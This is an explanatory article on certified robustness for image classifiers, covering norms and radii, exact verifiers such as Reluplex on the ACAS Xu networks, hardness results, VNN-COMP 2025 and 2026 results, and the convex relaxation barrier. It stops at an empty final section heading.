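# Certified robustness as neural networks grow, and its limits for driving and medical perception

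## What a robustness certificate says and how it is measured

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Interest in such proofs goes back to a discovery about image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, traces the discovery to two papers from 2013 and 2014. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could change a trained classifier's answer by adding a small, deliberately chosen disturbance to its input. Szegedy and co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and named inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. To a person, the altered picture usually looks the same as the original.

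Of the many defences that followed, the most successful is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. It makes attacks harder but does not prove the network robust, because a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate rules out every attack within its stated distance, including those not yet invented. Papers on the subject usually name autonomous driving and medical imaging as the applications where such a guarantee would matter most. The networks used in these applications have grown very large, and certification methods have only partly kept up with their size.

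### Balls, radii and proofs

A network receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Researchers scale these numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step in an 8-bit image file is 1/255. Two collections of labelled images dominate the literature. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so d = 3,072. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

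An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of d numbers. Its size depends on the choice of norm. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In l2 it is round, and in l-infinity it is a cube. A classifier f is robust at x, at radius ε, if

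f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A certificate is a proof that a particular network gives the same answer for every input within a radius ε of a particular input x. The certified radius r(x) is the largest ε for which a given method can prove this. The true radius ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets another answer. If the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, then r(x) ≤ ρ(x).

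Neither radius can be inferred from a network's confidence. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a single CIFAR-10 image. A standard network, ResNet-56, scored the top class 10.2 above the runner-up, yet a well-chosen l2 shift of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A second network, designed to have limited sensitivity, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. The tutorial also separates being robust from being certifiable. Heavy data augmentation may produce a model that is hard to fool but offers no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivially certifiable because there is an exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be so small that the classifier is fragile.

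The proof shows that the network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network confidently mistakes a lorry for open sky, a certificate at that image guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball. Proving correctness would require the true label, which a system in use does not have.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish certifying a test set from certifying each input as it arrives. The labels of a test set are known, so certifying it yields an accuracy figure. In use, the program attaches a certificate to each prediction; where it cannot, it declines to answer or refers the input to a person. If the check succeeds at radius ε and an attacker has changed the input by no more than ε, the network gives the same answer it would have given to the unaltered input. Rotating an image or putting a sticker on a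 road sign generally changes the input by far more than ε, so the certificate does not cover such changes.

### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

To turn certificates into a score, researchers fix a radius and count. Over N test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

certified accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and r(xᵢ) ≥ ε.

Papers also call this verified accuracy or certified robust accuracy. Putting the true radius ρ in place of r gives true robust accuracy, which is the quantity everyone would like to know and which is too expensive to compute for most networks. Empirical robust accuracy comes from attacking instead. It is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the best known attacks at radius ε, for which a standard battery called AutoAttack is the usual choice. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write out the relation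 between the three:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because a sound method never certifies a fragile input, though it may fail to certify a robust one. The right-hand inequality holds because every successful attack finds a real adversarial example, though a failed attack may have missed one. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, a certifier proves 55 of them robust, and attacks break 12 of the 80. True robust accuracy is therefore between 55 and 68 per cent. The other 13 correctly classified images were neither certified nor broken, so for each one either the proof or the attack was too weak, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

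Certified and empirical robust accuracy can be compared only for the same network, norm, radius and test images. Mangal and colleagues note that empirical robust accuracy depends on the date of the test, since a better attack can lower it at any time. A sound certified accuracy can only rise, through a tighter proof for the same network. Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball, assuming that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within each ball. If the inputs were closer, the balls around two differently labelled images could overlap, and no classifier could be both correct and stable at both.

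Greater robustness in a larger network can mean a larger certified radius at a particular input, or a larger share of inputs certified at a fixed radius. Certified accuracy at one ε measures only the second. The average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero, equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so certified accuracy at one ε can rise while the average radius falls.

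A claim that certified robustness "scales" is incomplete without a radius, because a larger network can have higher certified accuracy at one radius and lower at another. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained two versions of one design on CIFAR-10, with 64 million and 256 million parameters. The larger network had higher certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 (73.2 per cent against 71.2) but lower at 108/255 (43.3 per cent against 45.9).

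### From one norm to the other

Certificates in l2 and in l-infinity are not interchangeable. For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

The l2 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its l-infinity norm, where d is the number of input values, and it reaches that limit when every value changes by the same amount. An l2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√d, and no larger one without further information. On CIFAR-10, √d is √3,072, or about 55.4, so an l2 certificate of 36/255 covers only about 0.65/255 in l-infinity, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. At 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the same certificate covers about 0.09/255.

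For an l2 certificate to guarantee l-infinity robustness, its radius must be much larger than the l-infinity radius it covers. The 2021 paper *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* calculates that on CIFAR-10, covering l-infinity 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.4347, and covering 8/255 requires 1.739. The paper found no published result for randomized smoothing, an l2 method, at l-infinity 8/255, so it used one from work that had certified 24 per cent of test images at l2 1.75. At l-infinity 16/255, smoothing did no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. For a 224 by 224 image, covering l-infinity 8/255 would require an l2 radius of about 12.

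The loss comes from the conversion and does not necessarily reflect the network's actual robustness. A classifier with a small l2 certificate may well be stable in a much larger cube than the converted certificate covers, but showing this requires a proof designed for the cube.

### Customary radii and what they look like

The conventional l2 radius of 36/255 for CIFAR-10 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). The paper chose its l2 radii so that the ball would have roughly the same volume as an l-infinity cube already in use, through the formula ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞. For an l-infinity radius of 2/255, it reported an l2 radius of 36/255. The formula gives that number if d is the 1,024 pixel positions, but would give about 62/255 if d were all 3,072 colour values. Later work kept the figure. A ball and a cube of equal volume still cover different inputs, because in thousands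 of dimensions nearly all of the cube's volume lies far out towards its corners, outside the ball.

Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, as most papers on Lipschitz networks do. On ImageNet they use 36/255 and 1, the radius favoured in work on smoothing. Smoothing papers tend to report results over a range of radii. For example, *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses 0.25 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 3.5 on ImageNet. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) used radii of 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity for attacks on CIFAR-10. The certified l-infinity results collected in the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) are mostly at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on ImageNet.

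The table gives some of these radii in steps of an 8-bit image, first with the whole perturbation applied to one colour value and then with it spread evenly over all of them.

| Dataset and radius | Largest change to one value | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 36 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 108/255 | 108 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 127 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
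| ImageNet, l2 36/255 | 36 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, l2 1 | 255 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, l2 3 | 255 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 1/255 | 1 | 1 |

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand. In a photograph of 50,176 pixels, the change could be concentrated in one bright speck or spread across the whole image, too faintly for an 8-bit file to record. A radius of 36/255 would let an attacker change up to 1,296 values by one step each, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows more change, since every value in the picture can move by about 3 per cent of its range at the same time.

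Certified radii also have a natural upper limit. Li and colleagues note that at an l-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart. Researchers already certify at 0.3 on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports that any two digits in the set are at least 3.24 apart in l2 distance, and the usual l2 radius for MNIST, 1.58, is close to half that. The radii used for colour photographs are far below these limits.

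### Four routes to a certificate, and their cost per image

Exact verification uses a program called a complete verifier, which encodes the network and the ball as a system of constraints and searches until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time can double with each added neuron. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading tools could take as much as five minutes per image to settle up to 80 per cent of cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

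Convex relaxation replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network is proven robust; otherwise, the method can't determine whether it is. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the layers. Li and colleagues report that it takes on the order of l × w² operations for l layers of w neurons, the same order as running the network once. Tighter relaxations that track linear bounds take about w times as many operations.

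A Lipschitz network is built so that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the distance between their inputs. The certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by that constant, up to a fixed factor, so computing it takes one run of the network per image. Design and training are harder, because the network must classify well while its constant stays small.

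Randomized smoothing changes how a network is used without changing the network itself. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the majority answer, with a radius that grows with the noise level and the size of the majority. Because the noisy copies are a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1 per cent. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Faster hardware shortens these times but does not reduce the number of runs. At 110 seconds each, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would have taken about two months on that card, and Cohen and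 colleagues certified 500. A share near one half, estimated from 500 images, has a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way, larger than many of the improvements that later papers report.

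## Exact verification, from collision-avoidance networks to competition benchmarks

With unlimited time, a complete verifier would close the gap between certified and true accuracy, but in practice verification can take very long. Early tools could verify networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised this to 300.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

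Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and both speeds, and advises one of five actions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). The developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB and were exploring replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can test every input in a continuous range.

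Each hidden neuron is a ReLU, which takes a weighted sum y from the previous layer and outputs max(0, y). It is "on" and outputs y when y is positive, and is "off" and outputs zero otherwise. If every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver can check it quickly. But the states depend on the input. Each neuron that could be on or off within the region under study can double the number of cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ linear problems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

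Reluplex avoids most of these cases by delaying the choice. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and runs the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, while letting the two variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

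Reluplex was used to check ten properties, and the running times varied widely. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, averaging 11 minutes per network for one and 5 for the other. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, which took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and ran out of time on four more. One property of a single network took 50 hours, and another was never settled. In one case, Reluplex ran for 11 hours and found a real fault, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's.

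Katz and colleagues also tested robustness in the l-infinity norm at five inputs to one of the networks. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1. The time grew because more neurons can switch between on and off in a larger ball. At another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the largest robust radius for that input lies between those two values.

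### Why no fast method works on every network

The long running times have a theoretical explanation. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or".

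The encoding gives each variable one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of y over all m clauses, and it reaches m exactly when the values satisfy every clause. A program that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can.

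Network inputs are continuous, so the encoding must also rule out values strictly between 0 and 1. To do this, the paper requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε, but the condition as printed holds for every x from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds, because the condition can be replaced by requiring x − 2 × max(0, x − ½) to be zero. This expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

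An approximate answer might have been easier to get than an exact one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, show that in one norm it is not. They use the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. Suppose that the nearest adversarial example is at l1 distance r₀ and that a program certifies a smaller radius r. The ratio r₀/r measures how much the program gives away. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of

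(1 − o(1)) × ln n

for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible from a given collection, for which the same limit was already known.

A corollary gives a lower bound on running time under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm achieves the ratio above in time 2^o(nᶜ), where the exponent grows more slowly than nᶜ. Both results apply only to l1, not to l2 or l-infinity, the norms in which most papers report certificates.

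Narrow networks are no easier in general. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer. Their main results concern a network that runs repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, as happens when a network steers a machine step by step. They show that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The verification question is then whether some starting point in a given box reaches a given region within T steps, and its difficulty depends on how the limit T is specified:

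- If T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the question is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, a few digits can stand for an enormous number of steps. The question becomes NEXP-complete, which puts it provably beyond polynomial time.
- With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case.

For an ordinary network that runs once, only the first kind of hardness applies. Verification is NP-complete at width four, with no limit on the number of layers. According to Bournez and colleagues, a companion paper from 2026 proves NP-completeness at widths three and four by encoding 3-SAT directly. The simulation builds on a 2025 construction that needs only three neurons per layer but is exact only for specially encoded inputs, whereas a verifier must account for every point in a box. For smooth activation functions such as tanh or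 GELU, Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness at width six when the problem allows a small numerical tolerance. They conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth, or with the number of steps, even when width is limited.

All of these theorems are about the worst case over arbitrary networks. If P ≠ NP, every fast and exact method fails on some network, but the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic formulas and Turing machines. The theorems don't establish how hard a particular trained classifier is to verify, and a designer can build a network that is easy to verify, such as a Lipschitz network. Even for networks that weren't designed this way, the worst case can be far from typical. Weng and colleagues wrote two fast algorithms that certify a lower bound on the radius. On small networks, the bound was within a factor of two to three of the exact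 value found by Reluplex, and computing it was more than 10,000 times faster.

### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers combine fast bounds of this kind with case-splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best tools in this annual contest seem to be converging on branch and bound run on a graphics card.

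Many tools begin with an attack, because a counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the weighted sum y entering each neuron, valid for every input in the ball. A neuron is called stable if it is always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0). If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier encloses its output between straight lines, which introduces some error. The verifier then uses these bounds to compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival. If all of these lower bounds are positive, the proof is complete.

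If it is not, the program branches on an undecided neuron, creating one subproblem with y ≥ 0 and one with y ≤ 0, and recomputes the bounds for each. Every subproblem has at least one fewer undecided neuron, and the extra constraint usually tightens the bounds on the others. The program drops a subproblem when its bound becomes positive or its constraints contradict one another, and splits the rest again. The method is complete because a subproblem with no undecided neurons left is linear and can be solved exactly.

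For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), with the correct class leading by 1.5 − a − b. Both neurons are undecided and each can reach 1, so simple interval bounds allow the lead to fall to −0.5, and the check fails. Splitting on a separates the case x ≥ 0, where b is zero, from the case x ≤ 0, where a is zero, and the lead is at least 0.5 in both. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but two subproblems are enough here because deciding a also decides b. Tighter bounds that use linear functions of x would prove this case without any split, so a verifier has to balance the extra computation for tighter bounds against the number of subproblems they save.

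The tools differ mainly in how they strike this balance. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025, adjusts the slopes of its enclosing lines by gradient ascent, includes the constraints from each split when it computes bounds, and adds linear constraints, known as cutting planes, to tighten them. NeuralSAT, the runner-up, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records a new rule that excludes the combination elsewhere in the search. If a network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, splitting the input region into smaller boxes can take less computation. PyRAT, which came third, does this for small problems and splits on neurons for larger ones.

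### Training for stable neurons

The number of cases depends on how many neurons are undecided, so a developer can make verification faster by training a network to have fewer of them. During training, the program computes l and u for each neuron over the ball around each training image, usually with interval bounds, which take little compute, and adds a penalty when l is negative and u is positive. The network then learns weights that keep more neurons on or off throughout the ball. In the worst case, each neuron that becomes stable in this way halves the number of combinations left to check. It also removes one of the enclosures that loosen the bounds, so the first pass is more likely to succeed without branching.

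Penalizing unstable neurons restricts what the network can compute. If every neuron is stable throughout a ball, the network is linear there, and a strong penalty pushes it towards this state around every training image. The developer therefore has to choose the penalty's weight as a tradeoff with accuracy.

One benchmark in the competition includes networks that were deliberately made harder to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. The adversarial examples and the true radius at every input stay the same, and only the difficulty of the proof changes. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, some of them from ACAS Xu, and allows three times as long for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN still solved only 171 of the 220 instances, and no other tool solved more than 77. On the original ACAS Xu benchmark,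 three tools solved every instance. Two networks can therefore be equally robust but have very different certified accuracy under the same time limit.

### What the competition tools can solve

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same networks and properties, using rented hardware of equal cost. Each instance is one network, one property and one time limit. Whoever proposed the benchmark sets the time limits, usually so that all its instances fit into six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025 the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended-track benchmarks.

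The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The runs that Reluplex finished took about ten days of computing in total. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a third tool, nnenum, each solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds per instance, including the properties on which Reluplex had timed out. Hardware is far more powerful than in 2017, but the search methods have also improved. Three tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark made from random 3-SAT formulas, which uses the same kind of encoding as the NP-completeness proof. Those formulas have at most 100 variables, so solving them does not conflict with the theorem.

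Across the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95 per cent. This figure makes the field look stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. All 124 unsolved instances came from image classifiers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular and extended benchmarks. "Unsolved" includes timeouts, crashes and inconclusive answers, because Kaulen and colleagues report only the share of instances each tool solved.

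| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
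| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGG-16, was solved in every case, while the vision transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, were solved in only 62.5 per cent of cases. The number of parameters largely determines how much computation it takes to calculate the bounds once. How often the program has to repeat that calculation depends on how many neurons are undecided, which depends on the perturbation as much as on the network. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Changing one pixel moves most of the weighted sums only slightly, so few neurons are likely to cross zero. The lattice networks have just two inputs and a structure for which fast specialised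 algorithms exist. Transformers are difficult for a different reason. They multiply and normalise quantities that all depend on the input, and the verifier has to bound these operations as well as any ReLUs.

The solved shares are not estimates of certified accuracy either, because the benchmarks leave out some images. For the vision transformers, the proposers took CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity radius of 1/255 and removed every image that a strong attack could break or that a simple bound could already certify. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds each. These proofs are a gain from exact search, since the simple bound had certified none of those images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out the images that a simple bound can certify, but they keep some that have counterexamples.

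On CIFAR-100, another tool, NNV, officially won with 190 proofs out of 200 instances. But α,β-CROWN produced valid counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be false. For large networks, NNV can switch to a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the rules counted that method's answers as proofs.

Several benchmarks come from perception tasks, and their perturbations are small or their results discouraging. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks in which most weights are +1 or −1, with l-infinity radii from 1 to 15, apparently measured in 8-bit pixel levels. With eight minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 instances robust and found counterexamples for 43. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether an object classifier's output stays the same when an indoor robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100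 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. An object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. A detection counts as robust if at least one predicted box still has the right label, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team of two at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without branching, finished ninth.

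The time limits remained similar, at 100 seconds per CIFAR-100 instance and an average of 20 minutes per VGG-16 instance. At 20 minutes per image, verifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take almost two years on one machine. VGG-16, from a benchmark that dates from 2022, was still the largest network in the competition.

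## The barrier for convex relaxations

A convex relaxation can certify an existing network in polynomial time, without the case-splitting that makes exact verification slow. It minimizes the correct class's lead over each rival across a convex set that contains every combination of values the neurons can take. If the minimum is negative, either the network is fragile at that image or the lead is negative only at combinations that no input produces.

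### Intervals, lines and triangles

The common methods bound each neuron's weighted sum v between l and u, layer by layer. They differ in what they record about the output y = max(0, v) of an undecided neuron, one with l < 0 < u.

Interval bound propagation records only that y lies between 0 and u. To bound a weighted sum in the next layer, it takes the midpoint mᵢ and half-width rᵢ of each incoming interval and computes

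Σ wᵢmᵢ + b ± Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ.

This assumes that every incoming value can be at its worst end at once, even if no single input puts them all there.

Linear-bound methods keep track of how y depends on v by placing it between two lines:

λv ≤ y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with a slope λ between 0 and 1.

CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, set λ to 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each y with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until they reach a linear function a·x + c of the input alone. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of that function is a·x₀ + c − ε × Σ|aᵢ|, so no optimisation software is needed. Each layer needs its own backward pass, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers.

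The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, and the same upper line. The three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the graph of a single ReLU between l and u. Using all three constraints at every neuron requires a linear-programming solver, which is much slower.

### Two neurons that cancel

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) illustrate the differences with a small network that has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons, c = max(0, x) and d = max(0, x). The output is c − d, which is always 0.

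- Intervals place c and d each between 0 and 1, so they allow c − d to be anywhere from −1 to 1.
- The triangle relaxation gives c ≤ (x + 1)/2 and d ≥ max(0, x). The difference between these two bounds is largest at x = 0, where it is 1/2, so the output lies between −1/2 and 1/2.
- A relaxation that tracks both neurons together uses the fact that c = d at every reachable point. This is a linear equation, so it also holds throughout the smallest convex set containing those points, and the bound is exactly 0.

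The error in the triangle bound comes from the combination x = 0, c = 1/2, d = 0. Each neuron's triangle allows its own part, and no constraint links the two neurons. CROWN does no better than intervals here. Its upper bound on the output is (x + 1)/2 with λ = 0 and (1 − x)/2 with λ = 1, and each reaches 1 at one end of the range. A slope of 1/2 would give the same bound as the triangle. Fast-Lin, an algorithm by Weng and colleagues, uses that slope here because it always makes its two lines parallel, and α,β-CROWN can find it by adjusting the slopes.

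The error can grow with depth. Suppose a layer contains eight of these neurons and its output is the sum of four minus the sum of the other four. The output is still always 0, but the triangle relaxation now gives bounds of ±2 and intervals give ±4. If this output feeds a second layer of the same kind, the neurons there always receive 0, but the program has to allow for any value within the bounds it has just computed, so it treats all eight as undecided. Each further layer doubles the triangle bound and quadruples the interval bound. After ten layers the bounds are ±1,024 and ±1,048,576, although the network's output is always 0.

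Cancellation is less exact in trained networks, so their bounds usually grow more slowly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list this accumulation as one of three sources of error and expect it to be worst in very deep or recurrent networks. The other two are the area that each undecided ReLU adds and the loss of correlations between neurons in the same layer.

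### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, and it was unclear how much better they could get. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of them solve versions of the same convex relaxation. The family includes interval propagation, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and also methods such as Wong and Kolter's that work on the dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the first. They proved that solving the dual cannot improve on the best result of the original relaxation. For ReLU networks, no method in the family can therefore be tighter than the triangle relaxation with the best possible bounds at every neuron. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

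To test how much the limit matters in practice, they computed the optimal relaxation. This requires solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for each bound, and another for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time, although the networks were small. Some were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100, and others were convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

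The table shows some of their MNIST results for the network with two layers of 100 neurons, with error rates converted to accuracies in per cent. "Fast relaxation" is Wong and Kolter's method. The exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on the networks with ordinary or adversarial training.

| Training and l-infinity radius | No attack | After attack | Certified by exact solver | Certified by optimal relaxation | Certified by fast relaxation |
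|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 96.7 | 84.1 | 65.6 | 38.4 | 28.7 |
| With the relaxation, 0.1 | 95.9 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| With the relaxation, 0.3 | 60.8 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 33.2 |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the optimal relaxation closed less than a fifth of the gap between the fast relaxation and the attack. At least part of the remaining gap comes from the relaxation itself, because the exact solver proved robustness for another 27 per cent of the test images. The gap nearly disappears for networks trained with the relaxation in the loss, since training adapts their weights to the method used to certify them. At radius 0.3, however, such training reduced ordinary accuracy to 61 per cent.

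Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations that an attack could find. On MNIST, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for those trained with the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all models. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset because the experiment required so much computation, and the attack, rather than the relaxation, may account for some of the difference.

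### What later methods recovered

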